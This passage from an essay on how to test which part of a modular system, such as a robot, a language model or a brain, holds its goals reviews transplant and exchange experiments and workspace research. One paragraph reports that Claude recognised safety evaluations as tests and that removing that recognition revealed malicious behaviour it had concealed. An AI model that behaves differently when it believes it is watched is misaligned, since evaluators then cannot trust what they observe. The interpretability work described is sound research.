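The tester can also change the valuation robot gradually by scoring each plan as parcels + λ × final charge. The dock plan then scores 3 + 30λ and the charger plan 90λ, so the robot switches to the charger plan when λ passes 0.05. At that point, one parcel is worth 20 points of charge. This is more informative than replacing the whole formula because it measures how much weight the new goal needs to override the old one.

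The scoring formula in the valuation design meets the change condition for a goal-bearing component, and it also met the persistence condition for the substitute specialists the tester tried. The weights in the bidding design meet only the change condition, because a tidying specialist that bid 0.8 ended the deliveries even though the weights hadn't changed.

### A new rule under the same scores

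The tester can now restore the original scores and change how the arbiter uses them. If the arbiter in the valuation design picks the plan with the fewest parcels, the robot avoids deliveries, even though the formula still counts parcels correctly. So the formula holds the goal only together with a rule that favours high scores. A tester who treats the formula and the rule as separate parts should report that the goal depends on both.

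In the bidding design, picking the lowest bid has a stranger effect. The robot goes to the dock when its battery is low and to the charger when its battery is nearly full. Its delivery score is 0.29, exactly the same as when the tester doubles the weight on charging bids. But the robot with the doubled weight makes its two deliveries at charges of 75 and 85, whereas the robot with the reversed rule makes them at 25 and 35. Only the first pattern fits a robot that cares about its battery. (Giving both bids a weight of −1 would have the same effect as reversing the rule, so the claim that weights choose among the specialists' goals holds only for positive weights.)

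A threshold can change the robot's behaviour without giving it a new aim. If the arbiter ignores bids below 0.7, it always ignores the delivery specialist's bid of 0.6. The robot charges at 25 and stands still in the other six trials. It would also stand still if the tester removed the charger and left delivery as the only task, so by the test described earlier it has lost the competence to deliver.

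| Change to the arbiter | Choice at a charge of 50 | Delivery score over seven trials |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding design, unchanged | dock | 0.71 |
| Weight of 1.5 on charging bids | charger | 0.43 |
| Weight of 2 on charging bids | charger | 0.29 |
| Lowest bid wins | charger | 0.29 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | stands still | 0 |
| Valuation design, unchanged | dock | 1 |
| Highest final charge wins | charger | 0 |
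| Fewest parcels wins | charger | 0 |

The last two rows are also hard to tell apart, because a robot with only two plans goes to the charger whether it is seeking charge or avoiding parcels. Adding a third plan that delivers nothing and uses some charge, such as tidying the aisles, would help distinguish them. An arbiter that scores charge would always choose the charger over tidying, while one that minimises parcels would rank the two equally.

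### A random arbiter as a control

Any replacement arbiter has its own preferences, so to find out what the rest of the system contributes, the tester can install one that picks offers at random, regardless of their scores.

With one dock plan and one charger plan on offer, the robot then delivers in about half of the trials in either design. If three specialists each offered a trip to the dock and one offered a trip to the charger, a random arbiter would send the robot to the dock 75% of the time. The robot would look fairly committed to deliveries, but only because more specialists offered them. A tester who skipped this control might attribute the preference to the arbiter.

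The random arbiter is also a baseline for other replacements. In the valuation design, the delivery score falls from 1 to about 0.5 with a random arbiter and to 0 with one that scores charge. The further fall shows that the new formula steers the robot towards the charger rather than just removing its preference for parcels.

Seven trials are far too few for this control, because a random arbiter picks the dock in at least five of them about 23% of the time, which would match the untouched bidding robot. Repeating the set 20 times reduces the standard error to about 0.04.

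The random arbiter also has to keep its choice until the trip is over. If it chose again in every cycle, the robot would turn back and forth in the aisle and might reach neither place, so the tester would have destroyed its competence along with its preference. It's also worth installing an exact copy of the original arbiter as a control, like sham surgery in lesion research. If the copy changes the robot's behaviour, the installation itself is responsible for the change.

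### When specialists set the priorities

In real blackboard systems, the criteria are often harder to isolate. Hearsay-II's scheduler, for example, relied on a specialist's credibility ratings, and the program's overall aim, as Erman and colleagues describe it, was to construct the most credible interpretation of what the speaker had said. Credibility measured how well a hypothesis fitted the sound and the hypotheses around it. In one of their examples, the program must choose among "till Bob rings", "tell Bob rings", "till Bob brings" and "tell Bob brings".

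Suppose a tester changed the specialist that rates hypotheses so that it favoured any phrase containing "rings". The scheduler would then direct effort towards those phrases, and the program would probably settle on one of them, even though the scheduler's own rule had not changed.

Suppose the tester left the ratings alone and made the scheduler run the least promising action first. The program would waste time on poor hypotheses. Given unlimited time, it might still reach the same answer, because the final choice would still depend on the original ratings, but under a time limit it might never construct the right phrase. Both experiments are hypothetical, but they suggest that the scheduler contributed more to the program's efficiency than to its choice of interpretation. The design documents, by contrast, describe the scheduler as serving the overall goal.

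In BB1, a blackboard architecture from the 1980s, specialists devoted to control post the criteria on a separate blackboard, and the scheduler ranks the waiting actions by whatever criteria are posted there. Hayes-Roth (1987) explains in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* that this lets a system combine several ways of controlling its own actions, including planning in stages, seizing opportunities and reasoning backwards from goals.

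A hypothetical robot built on this model might have a control specialist that posts "most parcels" during the day and "most charge" at night. If the tester installs a new scheduler that obeys posted criteria in the same way, the robot's behavior doesn't change. If the tester replaces "most parcels" with "most charge", the robot heads for the charger, which suggests that the posted criterion holds the goal. But in the next cycle the control specialist posts "most parcels" again, and the robot turns round.

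The tester can compare a single edit with one that the program renews every cycle. If the robot goes to the charger as long as the edit is being renewed, the posted criterion determines which goal it pursues. If the effect of a single edit fades, some other part is supplying that criterion. The tester then replaces the control specialist with one that always posts "most charge". If the robot now charges day and night without further interference, the tester has found a part that sets the goal.

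The criteria may originate further back than the control specialist, which might take its timetable from a file. The control specialist might also have to compete for the right to post, in which case the current criteria help decide which specialist sets the next ones. The tester can break this loop by fixing the criteria while swapping specialists, then fixing the specialists while swapping the criteria. Weights that change with use, like Cognibit's, can raise the same difficulty because they might drift back after a tester resets them. The tester would then need to examine the part that defines success.

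### Finding a workspace without labels

These tests require knowing which part is the arbiter and which is the workspace, but the parts of a trained network or a brain aren't labelled. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) proposes a way to search for the workspace by measuring how activity in each part of a network affects the others.

The method takes a candidate group of units and treats everything else as its surroundings. In the linear version, the state z of the group changes according to

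z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t), y(t) = C z(t),

where u is the activity arriving from the surroundings and y is the group's effect on them. B describes how signals enter the group, A how they move around inside it, and C how they leave. A signal that enters, circulates for n steps and leaves again has passed through C Aⁿ B. Kanai collects these products for a range of n in one large matrix, and its singular values measure the strengths of the separate routes through the group.

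A good candidate has strong routes, several of them, and routes that link many different pairs of specialists. For groups of equal size, Kanai combines these requirements in a single score,

score = Q × (D/k) × G,

where Q is the total strength of the routes, D is the effective number of separate routes, k is the number of units in the group, and G measures how widely the routes spread over pairs of specialist modules.

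Q also depends on alignment, because a group can receive and send strong signals without the signals it receives affecting those it sends. Kanai included such a group as a decoy in a simulated network of 64 units. Two of its units mostly received signals and two mostly sent them. A simpler measure, based only on access to and from the rest of the network, was 4.107 for the decoy and 3.074 for the real four-unit workspace. Kanai's score was 0.245 for the decoy and 3.242 for the workspace. A densely connected hub scored only 0.668 because nearly everything passed through it along a single route.

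The planted workspace scored highest of all 635,376 possible groups of four units. It ranked only 36th by total connection strength, but it also came first on a standard measure based on shortest paths. A faster, less thorough search found exactly the right four units in 45 of 50 other simulated networks. This is good evidence that the score can recover a workspace that fits Kanai's definition in a network built to contain one.

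Observation alone may require a lot of data. In a nonlinear simulation, a model fitted to 500 observed steps ranked the planted workspace 36,319th, and the workspace did not rank first until the model was fitted to 32,000 steps. Controlled perturbations avoided much of this difficulty, so testers have a practical reason to intervene from the start when they can.

Kanai also applied the method to brain recordings from four macaques. Under deep anaesthesia, the combined score roughly doubled because activity became stronger and more predictable, even though incoming and outgoing signals became less aligned. A tester who relied on the combined score alone would have concluded that the workspace worked better in an unconscious monkey. Kanai therefore treats the separate components as the real result and the combined score as a search tool.

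The method gives the tester a starting point for questions about goals. Once the tester has decided on the group's size, the time span and the boundary of the system, the method identifies a group through which specialists could influence one another. It doesn't model how offers compete or why one wins. Kanai notes that a fuller model would need a value signal that strengthens some competing routes over others. The tester is looking for that signal, so after finding the workspace, they still have to find the arbiter and its criteria.

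### A workspace inside a language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from content instead of connections. People can usually report what they are conscious of, so the researchers looked in Claude, a language model from Anthropic, for internal activity that disposes the model to say particular words.

For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they estimated which pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts, so that a pattern counted only if it had the effect generally, not just in one conversation. They call the combinations of a few of these patterns the "J-space".

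Besides preparing speech, the J-space let the model hold concepts on request, use them for unspoken steps of reasoning and apply the same concept to different tasks. According to Anthropic, when the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". This loss of competence is consistent with a workspace that carries intermediate results, but it doesn't show where the model keeps its goals.

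Some other findings bear more directly on goals. In safety evaluations, the J-space sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had recognised that it was being tested. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had concealed. They can't have been the source of that behaviour, since it appeared without them. If the removal did no broader damage, it seems to have released a tendency the model already had, much as weakening a car's routine-driving specialist lets its alert specialists take over.

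In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, although the training hadn't targeted that behaviour directly. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement. This suggests that workspace content can help determine what a system aims for, as the instruction to count basketball passes does for people. But the words in the workspace, like the criteria in BB1, had an earlier source, because training had changed the network so that it produced them by itself in each new conversation.

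A tester can't yet replace the arbiter in such a model, because nobody has identified one. Gurnee and colleagues find no clearly separate input specialists, and they are unsure whether competition for the J-space resembles the sharp competition that workspace theory describes in the brain. The broadcast also happens in a single pass through the network's layers, without signals looping back.

The evidence comes from the company that makes the model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on it from outside in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers during the work, and the company's report changed partly in response. Their commentary is closer to a detailed review than to an independent replication.

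### Cutting workspace capacity to zero

When researchers build the workspace themselves, they can remove it cleanly. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, did this with small simulated agents in a grid world. Each agent saw two cues, a colour and a type of object, and had to remember both while moving around an empty room, then report them one after the other. Phua routed the cues only through the workspace's four memory slots, so no other part of the agent could access them.

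Phua trained 20 agents, each from a different random starting point, to imitate a hand-written program that had access to the rules. The program demonstrated the correct actions in 4,000 episodes. Phua then reduced the number of working slots without retraining the agents.

| Working slots | Episodes with both reports correct |
|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 28.1% |
| 0 | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row was almost inevitable, since the agents had no other way to get the cues. Their choices when reporting were right 14.1% of the time, about the rate for picking one of seven actions at random. Phua attributes the drop with two slots to limited capacity, but the agents had learned to read four slots, so some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar input.

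In a further experiment, Phua added random noise to the contents of the slots. The normal signal had a standard deviation of 1, and noise of only 0.04 reduced accuracy on the reports from 100% to 75%. At 0.10, the agents were close to guessing. Adding noise during training barely helped. Phua attributes this to the workspace broadcasting its errors along with its content. A related type of agent, with an added module to monitor the workspace, kept more than 80% accuracy at a noise level of 0.50. It stayed robust even when its actions bypassed the module, so the module can't be the whole explanation. In a smaller trial with five such agents, two fell to 75% at a noise level of about 0.17, so the advantage is less certain than the main result suggests.

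These experiments removed or disturbed a workspace that had no competitive arbiter. New content went into the first empty slot, or overwrote a fixed slot if all were full, so no offers competed for entry. The agents also had only one task and no rival goal. The drop to zero is therefore no evidence of where the goal was held, since removing a robot's wheels could also make it fail its task.

Sensitivity to noise matters for perturbation tests. Suppose a tester adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to both bids in the constructed bidding robot. At a charge of 50, the bids are only 0.1 apart, and the noise reverses the choice about 4% of the time. Raising the standard deviation to 0.10 increases this to about 24%. The same noise in the valuation robot's forecasts has almost no effect, because the plans differ by three whole parcels. The bidding robot is more easily disturbed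 because its bids are nearly equal, so its sensitivity is not evidence of which part holds its goal.

### Stimulating the brain's proposed arbitrator

Experimenters can't replace a person's arbiter, but they can temporarily disturb a brain region by sending magnetic pulses through the skull. An earlier brain-imaging study suggested that the inferolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the lower side of the frontal lobe, arbitrates between goal-directed and habitual control. On this account, the region tracks how reliable each system is and suppresses the habitual one when the goal-directed one should control behavior.

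*Causal role of the inferolateral prefrontal cortex* (Bogdanov, Timmermann and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 65 healthy adults. Seventeen received pulses in a pattern that inhibits the region. The rest were split into three groups of 16, which received an excitatory pattern, a pattern thought to have no effect, and no stimulation, respectively. The participants then learned which of two keys to press when they saw a fruit on a closed box. Pressing the correct key earned points and revealed a fruit inside the box, which in some trials was the same as the one on the outside.

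In the critical phase, a red cross marked two of the six fruits inside the boxes as worthless, and participants now lost points if they pressed a key for a box containing either. This is a version of outcome devaluation, and pressing anyway counts as a slip into habit. Participants who received the inhibitory stimulation made about twice as many slips as the other groups (p = 0.020 for the overall difference among the four). The excitatory pattern had no effect, perhaps because the other groups made too few slips to leave much room for improvement.

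Several details count against a general loss of ability. All the groups had learned the task about equally well, and when participants slipped, they mostly pressed the key that used to be correct. The effect was also concentrated in the trials that either system could handle. Before the critical phase, participants had to choose between two visible fruits, one of them crossed out, and the inhibited group did no worse at this. The goal-directed system may therefore still have worked when no familiar cue was triggering a habit, which would favour the arbiter explanation. But the groups were so small that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

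Bogdanov and colleagues say that the task doesn't measure arbitration directly, and that the region may contribute to goal-directed control in some other way. They also stimulated the region before the participants learned the task, so the stimulation could have changed how people learned. Exchanging a robot's part before training raises the same difficulty.

Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, stimulated a region higher up in the frontal lobe. Each of the 25 participants came for three sessions, with inhibitory pulses to the right side, the left side or the top of the head (the control site). In each session they made 201 pairs of choices. Each option in the first choice led to a particular second pair of options 70% of the time and to a different pair otherwise. The second choice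 sometimes earned money.

What people do after a rare outcome of the first choice shows how they choose. Suppose someone picks A, unexpectedly lands on the pair that usually follows B, and wins. A person who repeats whatever won last time will pick A again, while a person who uses a model of how the task works will pick B, because B is more likely to lead back to the winning pair. Smittenaar and colleagues call these model-free and model-based control. The distinction overlaps with the one between habits and goal-directed action, but isn't identical to it.

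Stimulating the right side reduced model-based control compared with the control site (p = 0.01). It didn't significantly change model-free control (p = 0.20), and the difference between stimulating the right and left sides wasn't significant either (p = 0.13). When the left side was stimulated, people with lower working memory capacity shifted more towards model-free control. The evidence that the right side has a special role is therefore modest.

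A shift in the balance between two systems doesn't show which part the stimulation affected. In the constructed bidding robot, whether the tester halves the delivery specialist's bid or the arbiter's weight for it, delivery loses 0.3 to 0.5 and the robot behaves the same way. Smittenaar and colleagues favour the equivalent of a weaker bid. They suggest that the stimulation disrupted part of the model-based system, making its predictions less certain and so reducing its influence. Bogdanov and colleagues favour a change in the arbitrator. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the competing signals before they reach the arbitrator, for example by combining stimulation with brain imaging.

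Even a clear answer might not locate the goal. If the arbitrator ranks the two systems by reliability, it would favour an accurate system whether that system was pursuing fruit, points, money or anything else. In the fruit task, the experimenters set the goal by awarding points and drawing the red crosses. The stimulation changed how closely people's key presses followed those crosses, but there is no sign that it made them want the worthless fruit.

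## Moving messages and parts between systems

Stimulating a brain region can't show whether a signal became weaker or the arbitrator treated it differently, because the experimenter has no copy of the signal. In an artificial system, the tester can record every message. A transplant takes a part's message from one run and inserts it as the same part's message in another run, while an exchange moves a whole part from one system to another. Tests developed by He and Wu use transplants to find which module of a network computes an answer. Their results concern computation, but a tester could adapt the design to study goals.

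### A network with one route between its modules

AFGW, He and Wu's four-module language model, has only 6.9 million parameters, and its design let them list every path from one module to another. Each input describes four objects, four people and four locations. As in the earlier football example, one module reads only the records of who holds each object, and another reads only the records of where each person is. The other two have no records and only compete for the workspace. When the question is "Where is the football?", the module that reads people's locations gives the answer, so it is the receiver, and the module that has the holder's name is the source.

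For each word or word fragment of its answer, the network runs four rounds in which the readers look up records and the modules broadcast their packets. The part that turns the result into words cannot read the workspace directly, so a message can affect the answer only through the receiver. He and Wu decided which records each module reads and which module answers each type of question. The network learned everything else, including what to put in its messages, from the correct final answers.

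The four main models were trained on two datasets, with two random starting points for each dataset. These models answered 98% of two-step questions about unfamiliar worlds correctly (2,006 of 2,048).

The first test, an ablation, set all broadcasts to zero. This lowered the models' accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on two-step questions, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that one reader could answer alone. The missing information explains only part of this loss. The best possible guesser using only the receiver's records would get 46% to 53% of the two-step questions right, but the models got 21% to 27%. They depended on the channel so heavily that they couldn't make full use of the information they still had. The same could happen when a tester unplugs a robot's specialist, so the size of a loss is a poor measure of what the missing part contributed.

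### One message and three possible answers

In the second test, the transplant, He and Wu replace the source's packet in the recipient run with the packet the source wrote in the donor run. In the recipient run, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor run, Bill is in the kitchen with the football.

| What the receiver does with the new message | Answer |
|---|---|
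| Ignores it | room, where Jeff is in the recipient run |
| Passes on a finished answer | kitchen, where Bill is in the donor run |
| Combines it with its own records | hospital, where Bill is in the recipient run |

Inserting activity from another run is a common technique called patching, but the usual choice of donor would hide the difference between the last two rows. If the donor differed from the recipient only in who holds the football, Bill would be in the hospital in both runs, and both rows would contain the same answer. He and Wu therefore used only cases in which all three answers differ, which they chose from the descriptions of the worlds before seeing any output.

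After the transplant, the models gave the third answer, which He and Wu call the hybrid answer, in 97.2% of cases (1,990 of 2,048), the donor's answer in 1.0%, and the original answer in 0.7%. Without the transplant, they gave the hybrid answer in 0.4% of cases. Replacing the packet with an identical copy changed nothing, and neither did transplanting a packet that no module later reads.

He and Wu also checked the test on small networks whose wiring fixes which part does the computing. Two of these could only relay an answer from the source, and two could only combine the message with the receiver's records. The test was correct in all 4,096 cases.

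A transplant can miss its target because the system itself makes mistakes. Four models with less training gave the hybrid answer in only 61% to 73% of cases, but in 90% to 96% of cases their answer matched what the same model gave in an ordinary run on the hybrid world, errors included. A tester should therefore compare a transplant with the system's normal behaviour in the corresponding situation, not with perfect behaviour.

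### How the message acts on the receiver

A message might change which record the receiver looks up, or it might affect the receiver's internal state directly. The third test separates these routes by intervening on the receiver's queries, the signals that select a record.

He and Wu first kept the transplanted message but restored the queries from the untouched run. The original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the message's effect depends on the changed queries. Keeping the original message and installing only the queries produced by the transplant gave the transplant's answer, also in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the changed queries alone are enough. Random changes of the same size to the queries preserved 93% to 97% of the transplant's effect, so the effect depends on the queries' content. When a second donor run gave the football to a third person, Cara, installing the queries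 from that run made the models answer with Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without them.

For the fourth test, He and Wu trained a variant with one source and three receivers, which had records of people's locations, colours and access rights. Transplanting one packet made all three receivers give their own hybrid answers in 84% of 1,024 episodes, compared with 3% without the transplant. The packet therefore carried information that several modules could use in different ways, as a broadcast should.

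### Models that only the transplant tells apart

The same architecture can also learn to relay. He and Wu trained two models from the same starting point and let the source read all the records in both. They scrambled the receiver's records of the answers throughout one model's training, so that only the source could work out the answer, and left them intact for the other model. They then tested both models with intact records.

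| Test | Trained with scrambled records | Trained with intact records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 512) | 511 | 512 |
| Correct with the workspace off (of 512) | 45 | 121 |
| Standard patch | donor's answer in every case | donor's answer in every case |
| Transplant with three possible answers | donor's answer in 511 cases | hybrid answer in every case |

Accuracy, ablation and the standard patch would lead to the same conclusion about both models, even though the models divide the work in opposite ways. He and Wu produced relays in four further models by scrambling the records in only a quarter of the training examples. These models passed on the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. This behaviour came from the training data, so a diagram of the modules couldn't have revealed it. Two robots with identical wiring could likewise hold their goals in different parts, so a tester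 should not assume that a result from one trained system applies to another.

Two other models had a working broadcast but hardly used it. One module read all the records, so it could answer two-step questions by itself. Both models answered every question correctly, and replacing the broadcast with another run's in all four rounds changed none of 2,048 outputs.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a channel that the system uses. He and Wu gave two models a second route between the readers and set the workspace to zero in half the training examples, so that either route could support an answer.

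| Number of cases (of 512) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no intervention | 364 | 363 |
| Correct answers lost with the workspace at zero | 22 | 6 |
| Correct answers lost with a broadcast from an unrelated run | 96 | 84 |
| Answers that the transplant moved to the hybrid | 76 | 134 |
| Answers that noise of the same size moved to the hybrid | 3 | 2 |

The transplant shows that the models were using the workspace's content, which the zeroing test alone would not have revealed. Zeroing the broadcast caused only a small loss because the models had trained without a broadcast, but not with a wrong one. Redundancy could hide a goal in the same way. If a robot trained with one specialist frequently switched off, a tester who unplugged that specialist would learn little about its influence when it is on.

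The competition for the workspace had a limited effect. In the models with less training, the learned weights gave the source at least 95.6% of the broadcast at the critical point and varied little between inputs. He and Wu also trained models with fixed weights of one fifth each for the four modules and the empty option. These were about as accurate as the main models and also combined messages with their own records. In the fixed-weight models, a single transplanted packet made up less of the mixture, so it had less influence, producing the hybrid answer in 1,835 of 2,048 cases. Transplanting the source's packets from three rounds worked as well as in the main models. The arbiter affected how much a message counted, but it had no rival aims to choose between, so the result can't be extended to arbiters that do have to choose between them.

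Most of this evidence comes from small networks that He and Wu trained themselves on invented facts. They also tried the method on an existing language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which first named an object's owner and then looked up that person's locker code in a table. Replacing the internal activity at the name with activity from another run raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The effect is clear but much weaker than in AFGW, perhaps because information about the owner can also travel by other routes.

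None of these conclusions identifies which part holds a goal. All the models had learned to give correct answers, and a model can do that equally well by relaying information or by combining it.

### A constructed transplant for goals

A constructed example of a robot shows what a goal version would look like. The robot has a planning specialist and an arbiter, and both receive a supervisor's instruction at the start of a run. Each scores three plans: going to the dock, going to the charger and tidying the aisles. The specialist then sends its scores to the arbiter. The instruction is to deliver parcels in the recipient run and to tidy in the donor run.

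| | Dock | Charger | Tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of either part when told to deliver | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Scores of either part when told to tidy | 0 | 2 | 3 |

In ordinary runs, the robot goes to the dock when told to deliver and tidies when told to tidy. The specialist and the arbiter always agree in these runs, so an observer can't tell whose scores determine what the robot does. The tester then inserts the specialist's message from the tidying run into the delivery run.

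If the receiver holds the goal, only the arbiter's scores count, so the robot still goes to the dock. If the sender holds it, the arbiter follows the specialist's scores, so the robot tidies. If the goal depends on both and the arbiter adds the scores, the totals are 3 for the dock, 4 for the charger and 3 for tidying. The robot goes to the charger, which neither part ranks first.

Unlike He and Wu's design, in which the donor and recipient worlds contain different facts, this one must keep the facts the same and vary only the instructions. If the warehouse had run out of parcels by the time of the tidying run, the specialist's message could report that. An arbiter whose goal was still to make deliveries might then leave the dock because it had received a false report, and the tester would mistake a changed belief for a changed goal.

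The compromise plan also has to score high enough with both parts. If the arbiter multiplies the specialist's scores by w before adding its own, the totals are 3 for the dock, 2 + 2w for the charger and 3w for tidying. The robot goes to the charger only if w is between 0.5 and 2. Outside that range both parts still contribute, but the robot's choice looks as if one of them held the goal alone. Raising both parts' scores for the charger to 2.5 widens the range to between 0.2 and 5.

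A trip to the charger could also mean that the unfamiliar combination of messages caused the arbiter to malfunction. The tester can repeat the experiment with the dock or tidying as the compromise. If the robot chooses the compromise each time, a malfunction is an unlikely explanation. If the robot tidies after the first transplant, the tester has shown that the message carried the new goal. However, the specialist may only have passed on the supervisor's instruction.

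### Exchanging an arbiter and its specialists

A transplant replaces one message in one run. Exchanging whole parts tests whether a goal goes with a part into another system. Suppose there are two robots with the same layout, one aimed at goal P and the other at goal Q. The tester builds all four combinations of arbiter and specialists and measures each one's goal score for P on the same discriminating trials. These figures are constructed:

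| | Specialists from P | Specialists from Q |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter from P | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Arbiter from Q | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The arbiter's effect is the average difference that it makes across the two sets of specialists:

[(0.95 − 0.20) + (0.85 − 0.05)] / 2 = (0.75 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.775.

The specialists' effect is the average difference that they make across the two arbiters:

[(0.95 − 0.85) + (0.20 − 0.05)] / 2 = (0.10 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.125.

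Together they account for the whole difference of 0.90 between the original robots. The arbiter meets both conditions for a goal-bearing component fairly well. Replacing it lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.20, and keeping it while replacing the specialists leaves the score at 0.85.

The interaction measures how far the effect of one part depends on the other:

(0.95 − 0.85) − (0.20 − 0.05) = −0.05.

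The specialists from P make slightly less difference when the arbiter is also from P, possibly because a score of 0.95 has little room to rise. But with 100 trials for each combination, the interaction of −0.05 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the tester couldn't distinguish it from zero. The arbiter's effect has a standard error of only 0.03.

He and Wu use the same arithmetic for their messages and queries, except that they start from the untouched run instead of averaging. If we start from the robot aimed at Q, the difference of 0.90 is the sum of 0.80 from bringing in the arbiter alone, 0.15 from the specialists alone and −0.05 from the interaction. In He and Wu's experiment, changing the message but not the queries had no effect on the share of hybrid answers, and the interaction was at most one case in 512, so nearly the whole effect came from the queries.

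When the interaction is large, the average effects are misleading. In the following constructed cases, the arbiter and the specialists each have an average effect of 0.45.

| How the goal depends on the parts | Both from P | Only arbiter from P | Only specialists from P | Both from Q | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P needs both | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Either is enough for P | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
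| Their effects add up | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the first robot, neither part can bring about P without the other. In the second, either part can do so alone, so replacing one part in the robot aimed at P would change nothing. A tester who reported only the averages would miss this difference and describe all three robots as holding half the goal in each part.

The tester should also record the scores for Q, because a low score for P might mean either that the mixed robot now pursues Q or that it pursues nothing. As in the earlier swaps, each set of specialists needs to offer plans that serve both goals.

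### Patterns to expect from an exchange

An experimenter can exchange the arbiter's selection rule and its salience criteria as separate parts, in which case "the arbiter" in the table below means only the selection rule.

The table gives idealised expectations. In the middle columns, the tester moves one part from the robot aimed at Q into the robot aimed at P. In the last column, the tester moves one part the other way.

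| Where the goal lies | Arbiter from Q | Criteria from Q | One specialist from Q | One part from P in the other robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arbiter | turns to Q | stays with P | stays with P | only the arbiter brings P |
| The criteria | stays with P | turns to Q | stays with P | only the criteria bring P |
| One specialist | stays with P | stays with P | turns to Q if it is that specialist | only that specialist brings P |
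| Several parts, all necessary | leaves P | leaves P | leaves P | no part brings P |
| Several parts, of which most are enough | stays with P | stays with P | stays with P | no part brings P |

The reverse experiment is necessary because a part can be essential to a goal even if moving that part to another system doesn't transfer the goal. If several parts are all necessary, removing any of them ends the pursuit of P, so a tester who only removed parts might conclude that the first one removed holds the goal. Testing the case in the last row requires moving parts in pairs or larger groups. The number of combinations doubles with each additional part, from 4 with two parts to 1,024 with ten.

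Real results will be less clear. A specialist that makes strong bids might turn the robot to Q only when the two goals are nearly balanced, so the tester should repeat an exchange with different starting charges or numbers of parcels.

### Parts that can't read each other's messages

Exchanges between networks often fail because the networks use different internal codes. *R3L* (2024) reports that networks with different random starting points develop different codes, even for the same task. One network's controller then can't use the signals that another network's encoder produces from images.

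Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, add a translator between the two parts. They collect pairs of images that show the same situation in different styles, such as the same stretch of racing track on a green background and on a red one. They use the internal signals each encoder produces for these pairs to calculate a linear transformation plus a constant shift that converts one encoder's signals into the other's. Neither part needs further training.

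They tested this in a driving game with encoders and controllers from separately trained agents. Average scores for different combinations ranged from −49 to 351 when the parts were joined directly, and from 626 to 859 with the translator. Even when both parts came from agents trained on a green background, joining them directly gave an average of only 175, compared with 822 with the translator.

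That comparison suggests a control for goal exchanges. Before mixing parts from systems aimed at P and Q, the tester should exchange parts between two separately trained systems that are both aimed at P. If the score for P collapses, the parts are incompatible, and a similar collapse after adding a part from Q would not be evidence about goals. Translation isn't always enough to make parts work together. In a spacecraft-landing game, the joined agents did much worse than the originals. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that small translation errors were enough to cause crashes.

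Ricciardi and colleagues measured reward on a task, but one of their controllers had learned to drive at a lower target speed. With translated signals, cars using that controller averaged rewards of 746 to 824 on the slow-driving task when the encoder came from an agent trained on one of the three background colours. This hints that the preference for slow driving moves with the controller. However, they always tested the controller on its own task, so the results don't show whether the encoder could shift the car towards a different speed. A goal exchange would also measure how fast the car drives when both speeds are possible.

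An older method, *Policy Stitching* (2023), divides each robot's policy into a task module and a robot module, then combines the task module from one policy with the robot module from another. Such swaps are well suited to testing whether a goal moves with a module. However, good performance by the combined robot would not show whether the task module determines what the robot aims at or only supplies information the robot needs.

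The translator could also introduce errors. A simple conversion based on matching images is unlikely to acquire a goal. But if a tester trains a more flexible translator on rewards, the translator might learn to favour one outcome, and the tester would then wrongly attribute this preference to one of the exchanged parts.

### Early attempts to find a movable goal

Several researchers have tried to change the goal of a small agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour. Many of them start from a proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022). The proposal assumes that a capable agent has a general search process that can work towards different targets. Researchers would find this process and the agent's internal concept for the target they want, then point the search at that concept.

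In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues report partly redirecting an agent by changing what they identified as its internal representation of the goal. Changing one number halfway through the network often sent the agent to a different place, although some places were harder to steer it to than others. The change may have moved where the network represented the agent's usual goal as being, rather than given the agent a new goal.

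*Trying to isolate objectives*, another early attempt, describes a search for the goal in an agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researcher first trained an agent on one reward, producing weights A, and then retrained it on another, producing weights B. If the retraining had changed only the goal, the difference B − A would contain that change, and subtracting it from A should make the agent avoid the second reward:

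new weights = A − (B − A) = 2A − B.

Even after brief further training to restore lost skills, the agent showed no visible tendency to avoid the second reward. The researcher concluded that retraining had probably changed much more than the goal, including the agent's habits of action and perhaps its model of the environment. There is also no reason why reversing a weight change should reverse a goal, so an agent that learns to fetch keys won't necessarily avoid them when the change is reversed.

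### Failed steering and successful grafts

*Searching for Goals*, an undated report that cites work from 2025, describes experiments on a larger agent, a transformer with about five million weights. The agent trained for a billion steps in Craftax, a simplified survival game in the style of Minecraft, where it gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters.

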